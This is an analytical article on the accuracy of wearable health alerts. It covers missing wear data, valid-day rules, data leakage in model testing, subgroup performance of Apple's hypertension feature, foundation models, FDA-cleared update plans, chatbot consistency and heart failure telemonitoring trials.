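|---|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing about the wearer | The device is still in the post | Less data, no bias |
| Missing at random | Facts that the researchers recorded | Younger people wear the watch less, and everyone's age is on file | Bias that researchers can correct |
| Missing not at random | The missing value itself | Someone takes the watch off because they feel ill | Bias that the data can't reveal |

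Tsanas and colleagues mailed out wristbands that were already recording, so most participants' data begin with two or three days when nobody was wearing the device.

Suppose half the people in a study are under 40 and walk 8,000 steps a day, and the other half are over 60 and walk 5,000. The younger group wears the watch on half the days and the older group on all of them. The average over all recorded days is 6,000 steps, which is 500 too low. Averaging each group separately and then averaging the two results corrects this, giving 6,500. The correction works only if, within each group, people walk as much on average on days they don't wear the watch as on days they do.

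That condition fails when people take the watch off because they feel ill. Suppose someone with heart failure walks 5,000 steps on a good day and 2,000 on a bad day, and wears the watch on 90% of good days but only 20% of bad ones. In the second month, the illness gets worse:

| | Good days | Bad days | True daily average | Average over worn days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 20 | 10 | 4,000 | 4,700 |
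| Second month | 10 | 20 | 3,000 | 4,077 |

Suppose a person's walking falls by 25%, but the watch shows a fall of 13% because it was worn irregularly. A program that warns of worsening heart failure after a 20% fall would give no warning, even though every step count it received was correct.

Researchers usually can't tell from the data whether recorded facts fully explain a gap, because they would need the missing data to check. *Long-term participant retention and engagement patterns* (Zhang, Pratap and colleagues, 2023) followed 614 people with a history of depression who wore Fitbit bands. Those who shared the least data had scored about four points higher on an eight-question depression form at the start. But in an analysis that also included age, study site and other recorded facts, the starting score made no difference to how long people kept sharing Fitbit data. Study site may explain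 much of the pattern, because participants at the Spanish site had the highest scores and also stopped sooner than those in London or Amsterdam. Illness could still have caused some of the gaps. The analysis used only the starting score, so it couldn't distinguish someone who took off the band because their depression got worse in the fifth month from someone who lost interest.

### How much people wear their devices

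*Continuous Movement Monitoring at Home Through Wearable Devices* (Farabolini, Baldini and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 studies of people with neurological, joint or similar conditions. Only eight examined compliance, or how much of the requested wear participants completed, and it ranged from 56% to 95.7%. Some of these studies measured hours per day and others the share of the whole study period, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Three-quarters of all the studies monitored people for two weeks or less, which is too short to show much about someone who owns a watch for years.

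Barua and colleagues analysed 271 people aged 65 or over who had been in hospital for a heart attack or a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. As part of a home exercise programme, they received a Fitbit for 90 days and wore it on an average of 76 days (84%). A clustering program grouped the participants by how their wear changed over time. One group of 142 wore the band on 98% of days, while a group of 18 wore it on 29% and a group of 10 on only 7%. In the group of 18, wear fell steeply in the second month.

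These patients also had more support than ordinary wearable owners, because an exercise therapist phoned them every week. Barua and colleagues cite research showing that fewer than half of American adults who own a wearable wear it every day.

The 18 people who wore the band least also walked less, about 4,800 steps a day compared with about 7,500 among the most consistent wearers. Another 27 people in the programme were left out of the analysis because they missed the final walking test. They were older than those in the analysis, and at the start they had walked 310 metres in six minutes, compared with 397.

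In the workers' study, the median participant wore the wristband on 67% of days, or closer to 70% counting from the day it arrived, with both figures excluding two people who never wore it. The median response rate for the weekly questionnaires was also 67%, but most participants answered less often after about three months. In some weeks, such as one in mid-July, almost nobody answered. Holidays are a likely reason, and researchers can allow for them because the dates are on record.

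Wearing a Fitbit takes less effort than answering phone surveys. After 43 weeks, 67.6% of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study were still sharing Fitbit data, while 54.6% were still completing surveys on their phones. Of the 204 people who answered the fewest surveys, 91 were among those who shared Fitbit data most consistently.

Earlier studies that relied on phone apps alone lost people much faster. *Indicators of retention in remote digital health studies* (Pratap, Chaibub Neto and colleagues, 2020) combined eight American studies from 2014 to 2019 with 109,914 participants. The median participant stayed for 5.5 days and completed tasks on two of them. In two of the studies, people referred by their doctor stayed for a median of 44 days, against four days for people with the same illness who had signed up themselves. The one study that paid its participants kept them for a median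 of 26 days. People aged 60 or over stayed longer than younger people, and Black, Hispanic and Asian participants were more common in the groups that used the apps least. *Dynamic Indicators of Adherence and Retention in Adults* (Hamitouche, Barkat and colleagues, 2025) still describes high dropout and low adherence in remote studies.

### Valid-day rules and what they cost

In *Digital assessment of real-world walking in people with impaired mobility*, Buekers, Chernova and colleagues (2025) asked more than 2,100 people with lung disease, multiple sclerosis, Parkinson's disease or a broken hip to wear a sensor on the lower back for a week. From 13,191 days of data, they calculated 24 measures of walking, such as step count and walking speed, for each of the four conditions, giving 96 combinations of measure and condition.

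They first worked out how many hours make a valid day. For each combination, they compared days with at least 14 hours of wear between 7 am and 10 pm with days of shorter wear, and looked for the point below which the result changed. Then they used the ICC to work out how many valid days give a reliable average. Averaging several days reduces the effect of day-to-day variation:

ICC for k days = variance between people / (variance between people + day-to-day variance / k)

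If a measure varies as much from day to day within one person as it does between people, one day of data gives an ICC of 0.5 and four days give 0.8, the level Buekers and colleagues required.

The order of the two steps matters because someone who wears a sensor for only three hours every morning could have a consistent step count, and therefore a high ICC, even though the count is always far too low. Only the test of daily hours would detect the error.

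More than 12 hours a day was enough for 65% of the combinations, and three days were enough for 67%. The experts recommended requiring both, without requiring a weekend day. Stricter rules would have improved the walking measurements but excluded more people. Raising the minimum to more than 14 hours would have removed up to 316 more participants, or 15%, and requiring five days instead of three would have removed 211 more. The people who wore the sensor least were generally in worse health, and the experts judged that losing them would do more harm than the extra measurement error.

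The rule therefore leaves a known bias in some measures. Step counts needed more than 13 or 14 hours of wear in all four conditions, because steps taken without the sensor are missing from the total. Walking speed depends much less on wear time, since people walk at about the same speed whether they wear the sensor for nine hours or 15. For studies that measure only the amount of walking, Buekers and colleagues suggest more than 14 hours of wear on at least two days.

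Studies have found very different minimum wear times. *Continuous Digital Monitoring of Walking Speed in Frail Elderly Patients* (2019) found that three hours a day for three days was enough to measure walking speed in frail older people. *Accuracy and Reliability of a Suite of Digital Measures of Walking* (2023) tested a wrist sensor on healthy people and found that the measures became reliable after about 16 days.

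A rule made for one device and purpose can be wrong for another. *Digital mobility outcomes to describe real-world walking during recovery*, a 2026 study of people recovering from a broken hip, used the same two sensor models and removed every day and week below the minimum. Hickey and colleagues plan to apply the same rule to knee-replacement patients who wear a Garmin wristband, with step count as the band's main measure. Buekers and colleagues found 12 hours too short for step count, so the rule is probably too lenient for the knee study. They also say it is unclear whether their results apply to sensors worn elsewhere on the body.

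### What missing data do to an alert's accuracy

Apple's reported sensitivity of 41.2% covers only people whose watch collected enough data to assess them. Effective sensitivity is the share of all users with hypertension who get an alert. As with unclear electrocardiograms, it equals the sensitivity among people with enough data multiplied by the share of users with hypertension who have enough data.

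Apple excluded 366 of the 2,229 people who enrolled (16.4%) from the analysis. If the same share of users with hypertension gave too little data to be assessed, effective sensitivity would fall from 41.2% to about 34% (0.412 × 0.836).

The effect grows as people wear the watch less. The last column uses the 45% prevalence of undiagnosed hypertension among people aged 60 or over:

| Share of users with enough data | Effective sensitivity | Chance of hypertension after no alert, age 60 or over |
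|---|---|---|
| 100% | 41% | 34% |
| 84% | 34% | 36% |
| 67% | 28% | 38% |
| 50% | 21% | 40% |

If people with and without hypertension are equally likely to give too little data, an alert is as trustworthy in the bottom row as in the top row, because missing data remove correct and false alerts in the same proportion. However, missing data make the absence of an alert less informative.

The 34% is an illustration, not an estimate of how the feature performs, because the 366 also include people Apple excluded for too little cuff data, and Apple doesn't report how many. Someone who wore the watch every day but forgot the cuff would count among the 366, although the watch could have assessed them.

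Apple's table lists 27% of everyone enrolled, about 600 people, as having hypertension, and the analysis included 585 people with hypertension. Very few of the 366 people left out of the analysis therefore had hypertension on record, probably because many had too few cuff readings to classify. If those few were the only cases lost, effective sensitivity would be about 40%.

Other differences could raise or lower the figure. Ordinary owners may wear the watch less than the participants did, but an owner who gives too little data in one month may give enough in the next. The 15-day minimum applied to the study's analysis, and the FDA summary doesn't state how much data the feature itself needs.

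The losses in Apple's study were also uneven. Based on the shares Apple publishes, the analysis omitted about 30% of the Black participants and about 13% of everyone else. Apple adjusted its comparisons between groups for age, weight and blood pressure, but no adjustment can show how the feature would have performed in the omitted participants.

### Losses after the alert

After a watch gives an alert, researchers still need the person to take a confirming test. The Apple Heart Study, funded by Apple, shows how many people can be lost at this stage. In *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation*, Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues (2019) recruited 419,297 people who reported no history of atrial fibrillation and monitored them for a median of 117 days. Participants whose watch detected an irregular pulse were supposed to have a remote consultation and then wear an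 electrocardiogram patch for up to seven days.

| Step | People | Share of those notified |
|---|---|---|
| Got an irregular pulse notification | 2,161 | 100% |
| Had the first remote consultation | 945 | 44% |
| Received a patch | 658 | 30% |
| Returned a patch with usable data | 450 | 21% |

The first three counts come from Moss, a physician who summarised the study. The patches showed atrial fibrillation in 34% of the 450 people who returned them, or about 153 people. Nobody knows how many of the other 1,711 people notified would have had it on a patch. If none of them did, the share among everyone notified would be 7%, and if all of them did, it would be 86%. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires assumptions beyond the data. Applying the 34% to everyone notified assumes that people who returned a patch were like those who didn't. But worried people may have been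 keener to finish, or people with obvious symptoms may have gone straight to their own doctor.

The 34% is also not the share of alerts that were correct, because intermittent atrial fibrillation could have stopped by the time people wore the patch. On average, they put it on 13 days after the notification and, according to Healio's *Apple Heart Study publication offers further insights on AF detection from wearables* (2019), wore it for 6.3 days. Perez and colleagues therefore also looked at notifications that arrived while people were wearing the patch, and 84% coincided with atrial fibrillation on the electrocardiogram. This is a fairer test of the algorithm, but it covers only people whose watch detected an irregular pulse a second time. They probably had atrial fibrillation more often than the average person who got an alert, which would make the 84% somewhat too high for first alerts.

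Perez and colleagues received fewer patches than they had expected. As a result, they said in a statement quoted by MedTech Dive, the study missed its target precision for estimating the share of notified people who had atrial fibrillation. Some people who did not return a patch still did not ignore the alert. Of the 1,376 notified people who answered a survey after 90 days, 57% had contacted a health care provider outside the study.

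Data were also missing for people who received no alert. MedTech Dive reports that 293,015 of them completed the survey at the end of the study, and 3,070 of these reported a new diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, more than the number of people the watch notified in the whole study. These figures don't give the watch's sensitivity, because nobody checked the reported diagnoses and the study wasn't designed to measure missed cases. Roughly 124,000 other people got no alert and did not complete the survey, so any diagnoses among them are unknown.

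### Filling gaps and reporting them

The simplest remedy is to report the gaps in the data, but few researchers do. Of the 72 studies that Farabolini and colleagues reviewed, four explained how they handled missing data and eight included a diagram showing how many participants remained at each stage.

Imputation means replacing a missing value with an estimate. Barua and colleagues divided the 90 days into blocks of 15 and gave each unworn day the average of the worn days in the same block. If a block had no worn days, they used the average from the most recent block that had some. For the person with heart failure in the earlier example, a similar method would assign 4,700 steps to each of the ten unworn days in the first month. The monthly average would still be 700 steps too high, but it would appear to rest on 30 days of data instead of 20. Barua and colleagues expect their estimates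 to be sound for the 90% of participants who wore the band most and probably biased for the rest.

They recommend multiple imputation for future work. A program fills each gap several times with different plausible values predicted from the recorded data. Researchers then analyze each completed copy and combine the results, and the margin of error widens where the copies disagree. This reflects uncertainty better than filling each gap with a single average. However, the usual form assumes that the recorded data explain the gaps, so it doesn't solve the problem of people who take the watch off because they are ill.

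Researchers can test how much that assumption matters by changing it. In the heart failure example, they might assume that the person walked half as far on unworn days as on worn ones. The average for the first month would then be about 3,900 steps, close to the true 4,000. They could not know that half was the right guess, but they could try several values and see whether their conclusion held. Hickey and colleagues plan such tests for their questionnaires, because patients with more pain or with complications may be less likely to answer. In their main analysis, they will use multiple imputation for the questionnaires but leave gaps in the wearable data unfilled.

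Developers can also train a model to handle gaps in the data. Barua and colleagues suggest autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress data and then rebuild it. Google's WavesFM was trained in a similar way, by filling in hidden parts of week-long recordings. But the gaps in training may not resemble those at home. If developers hide pieces at random, the model learns to fill a gap with values similar to those in the surrounding hours, and it will do the same when the wearer has taken the watch off because of a fever.

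A model may also learn from gaps in the data. In the study by Barua and colleagues, the 18 people with low wear improved their six-minute walk by about 38 metres less than the most consistent wearers, after adjustment for age, illnesses and other factors. Wear could therefore help predict recovery, but the prediction could fail for someone who takes the band off for an unrelated reason, such as a skin rash or a new job.

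Some researchers avoid gaps by choosing participants who are likely to wear the device. Pratap and colleagues discuss using a run-in period of a week or two before the main study to drop inactive participants. They note that this strengthens the statistics but doesn't make the participants more representative. An accuracy figure from such a study would apply only to committed wearers.

A minimum-data rule stops a model from assessing someone on too few recordings. As with a valid-day rule, a stricter minimum makes each result more reliable but gives fewer people a result. An average over 15 days has about 1.4 times as much random scatter as an average over 30. But if a looser minimum let Apple's watch assess 92% of users with hypertension instead of 84%, it would find more of them as long as its sensitivity stayed above about 37%. The FDA-cleared plan for future changes allows Apple to lower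 the minimum without a new application if testing shows that the feature performs no worse than the first release.

Whatever the minimum is, the phone could notify users who haven't met it. Currently, a 65-year-old who gets no notification can't tell whether the score was low, which leaves a 34% chance of hypertension, or the watch collected too little data, which leaves the chance at 45%. A monthly "not enough data" message would distinguish the two cases with almost no downside. People who can't wear the watch for long enough, such as a nurse whose hospital bans anything on the wrist, would get this message every month, so it should also advise them to check their blood pressure with a cuff.

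## New people, new devices and model updates

A study measures a model's accuracy for particular people wearing a particular watch with particular software. If any of these changes, the accuracy can change too. Some studies also test a model in ways that overstate its accuracy, and the overestimate becomes apparent only when people outside the study start using the product.

### Testing a model on people it already knows

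Developers usually cut long recordings into pieces of a few seconds and split them between a training set and a test set. If they split the pieces at random, data from the same person end up in both sets, which researchers call leakage. The model can then score well on the test by recognising the person and repeating the answer it learned for them. This is often easy because sensor data carry what *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* calls "digital fingerprints" of the wearer.

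*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* shows the effect with four imaginary people and a model that detects Parkinson's disease from walking speed. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres a second, and the two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. If the developer tests each person with a model trained on the other three, the model gets the slow healthy person and the fast patient wrong, so its accuracy is about 50%. If each person instead has ten recordings and the developer holds out one recording at a time, the model has trained on nine others from the same person at the same speed. Its accuracy is then 100%, although it is no better at detecting Parkinson's disease in new people.

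Mousavi, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram*, measured the inflation on real data. They used 30-second electrocardiograms that 7,412 people had recorded themselves outside the clinic, each paired with cuff readings taken within 3.5 minutes. They trained models to estimate blood pressure and tested them in two ways. The table shows the correlation between estimated and measured pressure:

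| | No person in both sets | Recordings sorted at random |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic, men | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Systolic, women | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Diastolic, men | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Diastolic, women | 0.38 | 0.65 |

Leakage may not explain the whole gap, because the random version used every recording, including 3,689 from one person, while the other version used at most six per person. But the results without leakage were poor. For men's systolic pressure, the average error was 11.8 mmHg, compared with 12.3 for guessing the same average value for everyone. The model's inputs also included age, so even that small improvement may not come from the heart's electrical signal. Mousavi and colleagues concluded that an electrocardiogram can't give a reliable blood pressure, but they might have called the results promising if they had used only the random split.

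PPG models have the same problem. *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG From Methods to Clinical Translation* cites a benchmark in which most models were only modestly better than guessing the average when tested on new people, and some were no better. It also describes an inspection of the published code for PPG2ABP, a model with a reported systolic error of 5.7 mmHg. The code randomly split overlapping ten-second segments between the training and test sets, so the same patients were in both.

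Putting different people in the training and test sets doesn't prevent every data leak. *Context-Augmented, Session-Calibrated Blood Pressure Tracking from Photoplethysmography* (2026) describes one in models that predict how much blood pressure has changed since a cuff calibration. The data include the calibration reading itself, for which the change is about zero. If an input identifies that row, the model can predict it correctly without using the photoplethysmography signal.

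A large number of recordings can also come from a small number of people. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) describes a field in which datasets contain thousands of records from tens of independent people, and researchers usually calculate results over the records. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on 10,000 recordings from 20 people. Treating the recordings as independent gives a margin of error of less than one percentage point. If the model tends to be right on nearly all of a person's recordings or wrong on nearly all of them, the margin is closer to 17 points.

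Apple kept each participant in only one of its development sets, according to the FDA summary. Cao and colleagues also split their labelled data by person when they tested WavesFM, but their reported group sizes total 15,700 people and the dataset has 11,736. This is probably a clerical error, but outsiders can't check because the data are private.

### From the clinic to the home

Testing a model on new people from the same hospital, wearing the same sensor, gives little evidence of how it will perform at home. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence and Wearable Inertial Measurement Units in Medicine*, by Smits Serena, Hinterwimmer and colleagues, reviewed 122 studies from 2008 to 2023 that applied machine learning to data from wearable motion sensors. Of these, 77% took place in clinics or laboratories. The median study had about 50 participants, but the review excluded studies with 20 or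 fewer, so the typical study in the field is probably smaller.

Researchers prefer to collect data in the clinic because the recordings are clean and someone can see that the patient is doing the task. At home, the model receives signals that were not in its training data. A model trained to recognise a Parkinson's tremor in patients sitting with their hands in their laps may mistake the rhythm of toothbrushing for a tremor.

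For blood pressure, the gap comes partly from the reference standard. Continuous readings come from a catheter in an artery, which doctors insert only in people who are critically ill or having surgery. The best labels, and the big public datasets, therefore come from intensive care and operating rooms. Unlike people wearing a watch at home, these patients are often sedated, and hospital-grade sensors record their pulse.

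*Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG From Methods to Clinical Translation* collects studies of what happens when models leave such data:

- One team trained models on intensive care patients and tested them on seated volunteers, then did the reverse. The models lost nearly all their predictive power in both directions. Of 31 features of the pulse wave, 20 differed significantly between the two groups even after adjustment for heart rate.
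- Another team's best uncalibrated model had a systolic error of 13.9 mmHg on the kind of data it was trained on, and between 10.0 and 18.6 on other datasets. The errors followed the difference in blood pressures between the training and the test data.
- In people who wore a wrist device at home and a 24-hour cuff, the average error was about 14 mmHg for systolic pressure and 10 for diastolic.

The lowest errors in the review are about 2 mmHg, and they come from studies that don't report keeping people separate.

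Apple's main study doesn't have this weakness, since participants wore the watch at home for 30 days, but many newer research models do. *Unlocking the Specialization Capability of PPG Foundation Models for Wearable Signals* (2026) notes that developers have hardly tested general-purpose PPG models on wearable data from real clinical settings.

### Tests that leave out the difficult cases

A detector looks better if the study compares only the very ill with the very healthy. Apple's results allow a direct calculation, because Apple published them by category of blood pressure. Suppose Apple had recruited only people with normal pressure and people with stage 2 hypertension:

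| | All participants | Normal and stage 2 only |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.2% | 53.7% |
| Specificity | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 5.35 | About 11 |

The algorithm is the same in both columns. For someone with a 30% chance of hypertension before the alert, the chance afterwards is 70% in the first column and 83% in the second.

Such a study would leave out about a third of Apple's participants (612 of 1,863). Among them, an alert was only 1.7 times as common in people with stage 1 hypertension as in people with elevated blood pressure, so alerts hardly separate the two groups. Apple deserves credit for including these people in its main result.

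Healthy adults were the most common participants in the 30 wearable studies that Gu and colleagues reviewed. A model that separates healthy volunteers from patients with advanced disease may be of little use for assessing a 70-year-old with a slight limp.

Most recordings in public blood pressure datasets come from people in the normal range, so a model can have a low average error and still fail at the extremes. In the study by Mousavi and colleagues, the estimates clustered around the average of the training data. The men's average systolic pressure was 127 mmHg. A man whose true pressure was 165 mmHg and whose estimate was close to that average would see a reading nearly 40 mmHg too low, even though the published average error was near 12 mmHg. Developers can reveal such failures by reporting errors separately for low, normal and high pressures.

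### Apple's results by age, weight and skin tone

A model can also work badly for one group despite good overall accuracy. Apple compared groups by dividing one group's sensitivity by the other's, and did the same for specificity, after adjusting for age, sex, body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height), race and blood pressure. A ratio of 1 means that the watch does equally well in both groups on that measure. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

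| Groups compared | Ratio of sensitivities | Ratio of specificities |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 / 60 and over | 0.69 (0.55 to 0.85) | 1.09 (1.04 to 1.15) |
| BMI up to 30 / over 30 | 0.67 (0.55 to 0.81) | 1.06 (1.02 to 1.11) |
| Lighter skin (types I–IV) / darkest skin (V–VI) | 1.11 (0.84 to 1.47) | 0.98 (0.93 to 1.02) |
| Not Asian / Asian | 1.42 (0.86 to 2.35) | 1.00 (0.97 to 1.04) |
| Hispanic / not Hispanic | 1.41 (1.07 to 1.88) | 1.02 (0.97 to 1.06) |

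The watch detects hypertension only about two-thirds as often in younger people as in older people, and the gap between leaner and heavier people is similar. It also gives younger and leaner people fewer false alarms. Apple hasn't reported whether the age and weight effects multiply. If they do, the watch detects hypertension in lean people under 60 less than half as often as in heavy people over 60. The FDA summary describes this pattern as clinically acceptable because older and heavier people are at higher risk. That is a fair reason to want more alerts in those groups, but the watch is still more likely to miss hypertension in younger and leaner people.

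The result for skin tone is inconclusive. If the watch's sensitivity is 42% in people with lighter skin, the interval allows anything from 29% to 50% in people with the darkest skin. Pigment weakens the light signal, so a loss of sensitivity is plausible, and the study can't rule out a drop to 29%. The summary treats a difference as non-significant if the interval includes 1, and concludes that there was no clinically meaningful difference by sex, race or skin tone, but an interval that includes 1 doesn't establish that.

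The interval is wide because sensitivity depends only on participants who have hypertension, and the 585 of them were divided between the groups. It narrows with the square root of the number of people, so Apple would have needed roughly nine times as many people with hypertension, or about 5,000, to get a ratio accurate to about 10% either way. The specificity intervals are much narrower because there were more than twice as many people without hypertension, and nearly all of them got the right result.

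The interval for Asian participants is wider still. The summary describes their results as on par with everyone else's after adjustment, but the estimate is 1.42 and the interval extends to 2.35. Asian participants were younger on average (43.0 years against 50.9) and had a lower BMI (27.7 against 30.9), and the adjustment removes the effect of both differences. That helps to show whether ancestry itself matters to the algorithm, but an Asian buyer who is 43 and lean also needs to know that the watch finds fewer cases in people of that age and build.

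Six of the 16 ratios in Apple's full list appeared significant, though only about one would be expected to by chance alone. The higher sensitivity in Hispanic participants could be due to chance, since nobody has offered a reason for it.

### Foundation models

Developers increasingly build several health features on one large model, called a foundation model. They train it in the same two stages as Apple's hypertension feature, adding a small model trained on labelled data for each condition. Google uses two foundation models in its watches. WavesFM works on the raw pulse and movement signals, and the large sensor model works on minute-by-minute summaries such as heart rate and steps.

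| Model | Unlabelled data | Labelled data | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's feature extractor | Over 86,000 people | Home cuff readings, over 9,800 people | Hypertension notifications |
| WavesFM | About 324,000 people | Questionnaire answers, 11,736 people | Blood Pressure Trends |
| Large sensor model | Over a trillion minutes from 5 million people | Clinical blood tests | Insulin Resistance Trends |

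The WavesFM row describes the research paper, and Google may have used other labels for the product. The figures for the large sensor model are from Thng. According to *BCG-FM* (2026), an earlier version used up to 40 million hours of data from 165,000 people, so the amount of data has grown about 400-fold.

To test how much pretraining reduces the need for labels, Cao and colleagues gave WavesFM labels from only about 1,000 people and compared it with models that learned to combine the same signals from those labels alone. WavesFM had an average ranking score of 0.719 over its 58 questions, where 0.5 is chance, and the best rival had 0.667. To check whether WavesFM merely detects who is old or heavy, they also tested a model that used only age, sex and BMI. It did substantially worse overall, so the pulse and movement data do add information.

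Some of their advantage may come from detecting the effects of treatment. One of the largest gains over a model that used only heart rate and movement summaries was in identifying people on calcium channel blockers, a common type of blood pressure drug (0.801 against 0.691). These drugs relax the arteries and change the pulse wave, but the people a hypertension alert is meant for aren't taking them.

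Outsiders have had little chance to test the original models, because the companies keep both the models and the data private. Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMHC*, rebuilt two of them: the large sensor model, and the Apple model of daily behaviour that Erturk and colleagues had described. Most of the team work at universities and two are at Google. They trained the copies on data from a public heart study with 11,894 participants and set them 32 prediction tasks. As a yardstick they used a simple linear model with age, sex, BMI and averages of the wearable data. The table shows how much each model reduced the yardstick's error, with a minus sign where it was worse:

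| Model | All 32 tasks | Medical conditions and risk | Vital signs and blood tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's large sensor model, rebuilt | +16.5% | −1.3% | +27.0% |
| Decision trees on 495 hand-designed features | +12.3% | −1.8% | +16.8% |
| Apple's behaviour model, rebuilt | +5.3% | −2.6% | +8.8% |

No model beat the simple baseline on medical conditions, the category that matters most for health alerts. This result may not carry over to the products themselves. Apple trained its original model on 30 to 50 times as many hours of data, and only the baseline received age, sex and BMI directly. The medical labels were also self-reported, without dates of diagnosis. Still, simple models are harder to beat than they look, so a developer who claims that a large model detects disease should show that it outperforms a simple one.

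In *Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment*, Kataria, Wu and colleagues (2025) similarly found that models pretrained on PPG did best overall in 23 tests, but older methods trained from scratch beat them on some clinical measurements. PPG pretraining helped most clearly with things the pulse wave directly reflects, such as atrial fibrillation and vital signs. The largest version of a model was best only about a third of the time.

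More unlabelled data can't make up for a shortage of labelled clinical data, partly because pretraining need not teach the model anything about the condition. When Cao and colleagues used all the labelled participants instead of 1,000, WavesFM's average score rose from 0.719 to 0.767.

The other reason is that unlabelled data don't make test results more precise. The width of the confidence interval for Apple's sensitivity estimate depends on the number of participants who had hypertension by the cuff, which was 585. Data from another five million unlabelled watches would not narrow it, because nobody knows which of their owners have the condition.

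### New sensors and new software

A model can lose accuracy when the device changes, even for the same wearer. A new watch may have LEDs of a different colour or at a different distance from the detector, which changes the shape of the recorded wave. New firmware may filter the signal differently before the model receives it. Developers also compress models to save battery, for example by storing the weights with fewer digits. *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG From Methods to Clinical Translation* therefore recommends testing the compressed version that runs on the watch, at the watch's own sampling rate, as well as the full version on the developer's computer.

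Cao and colleagues call transfer between different sensors an open problem. WavesFM did better than three public PPG models on Google's data, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the other models were trained on data from different devices.

A model may also learn to recognise the device. If a hospital gives its heart failure patients this year's watch while the healthy volunteers use their own older ones, a model could separate the groups by the watch and would fail as soon as healthy people upgraded. *From Biosignals to Bedside* recommends testing on devices that were not in the training data. Schuetz and colleagues used data from 92 models of phone and watch over more than a decade, and they say they didn't test for this shortcut or for the effect of changes in Apple's software.

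Retraining a model on new data can raise its average accuracy while making it less accurate for some group of users, and the average alone does not show the decline.

### Apple's agreed plan for updates

In the United States, a significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new application to the FDA. Since a law of December 2022, a company can instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA clears the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without applying again. Apple's hypertension feature has such a plan, and it allows Apple to:

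- change the characteristics of the PPG signal that goes into the model, and how the model processes it
- add demographic information as an input
- retrain the model and adjust its basic settings
- store the model's numbers with fewer digits
- change the rule that triggers a notification, and reduce the minimum data for one

Apple must lock each new version before release, as it did the first. Changing the intended use, for example to include monitoring people who take medication, could require a new application.

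Apple's plan tests updates in two ways. For an algorithm update on existing watches, participants wear one watch, and Apple has to show that the new version is non-inferior to the first release, meaning it is worse by no more than a fixed margin. For an update that comes with a new watch, participants wear two watches at once, one on each wrist, so that a difference between them is due to the watch and not to a change in blood pressure. Apple assigns the wrists at random, and participants swap the watches on day 15 of 30 because people move one hand more than the other.

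The first release is a good benchmark for later versions. If the margin were five percentage points and Apple compared each version only with the one before, three updates that each lost four points would all pass, and the feature would end up 12 points worse. The second update would fail a comparison with the first release, because it would be eight points worse.

The public summary leaves out the margin, the number of participants and the pass marks, so outsiders can't judge how strict the tests are. Demographic inputs deserve the closest attention, because a model that uses the wearer's age could pass the test by alerting more people over 60, which raises its overall sensitivity, while detecting fewer cases in younger people, for whom its sensitivity is already lower. The plan sets demographic requirements for the test participants, but the summary doesn't state whether the model has to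 perform as well as before in each group.

Google's Blood Pressure Trends has no FDA clearance, so it has no FDA-cleared plan for model updates. Google can change the model without showing the FDA any test results.

### Chatbots that interpret wearable records

Companies now add chatbots that explain wearable data to users. Google's Health Coach, built on its Gemini language models, is meant to explain the trends that a Pixel Watch or Fitbit band detects and to suggest changes in habits. A footnote in Thng's announcement tells users to check responses for accuracy and warns that "results may vary".

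A language model can give different advice on Monday and on Tuesday from the same week of data, because it usually picks each word partly at random from a list of likely ones. Apple's locked algorithm, by contrast, gives the same score every time it processes the same recording. If a chatbot calls a certain record worrying 30% of the time and normal the other 70%, two people who submit that record would get conflicting answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). A developer can reduce the randomness, but a small change in the wording of the question may still change the answer.

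A company could measure consistency without recruiting anyone by submitting the same 100 records 20 times each and counting how often the conclusion changes. It could repeat the test after every update. Google's announcement doesn't include such a figure, so buyers don't know how much the results vary. The test wouldn't show whether the answers are correct, because a chatbot could give the same wrong answer every time.

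In a first test of accuracy, Schuetz and colleagues also gave their prediction tasks to Gemini models, with either no worked examples or a few. The language models, including versions that worked as agents, generally did worse than the conventional models. The comparison somewhat favours the conventional models, which had learned from thousands of labelled participants, and newer language models may do better. But it is close to what happens when a device owner pastes a month of heart rates into a chatbot and asks what is wrong. If a language model can't predict a condition from the record better than a linear formula can, its fluent explanation of that record makes the owner more confident without giving them more information.

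It would be safer for the chatbot to explain a tested model's result than to interpret the raw data itself, but someone would still have to test the explanation. Apple studied how people understood one fixed notification, whereas a chatbot can write any number of sentences, and no company can check them all in advance. One of them might tell a user that a flat blood pressure trend means they don't have hypertension, a conclusion Google warns against in its small print.

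## Whether monitoring improves patients' health

An accurate alert improves the wearer's health only if it leads to a useful treatment that they aren't already getting. Someone has to offer the treatment in time, and the wearer has to accept it. Sensitivity and specificity don't measure whether this happens, so evidence of clinical utility has to come from other studies.

### From an alert to a better outcome

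More trials have tested monitoring in heart failure than in any other condition. In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly, and fluid collects in the lungs and legs, often over days or weeks, until the patient can't breathe properly and goes to hospital. Diuretics, drugs that make the kidneys remove water, can often prevent the admission if a doctor raises the dose early enough.

OptiLink-HF, a German trial described by Spethmann, Hindricks and colleagues (2024) in *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure*, enrolled 1,002 patients with implanted defibrillators that could also sense fluid in the chest. It switched on fluid alerts for half of them. The alerts did not reduce deaths or cardiovascular admissions. A technical fault kept 24% of the alerts from reaching the doctors, and doctors handled 40% inappropriately, for example by contacting the patient too late or not at all.

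A correct alert may also require no action. *Impact and safety of remote monitoring of heart failure patients* followed French patients whose implants combined several signals into one warning. Fewer than half of the alerts led to a change in treatment, mostly because doctors found the patient stable or improving. An alert came before 67% of the heart failure admissions.

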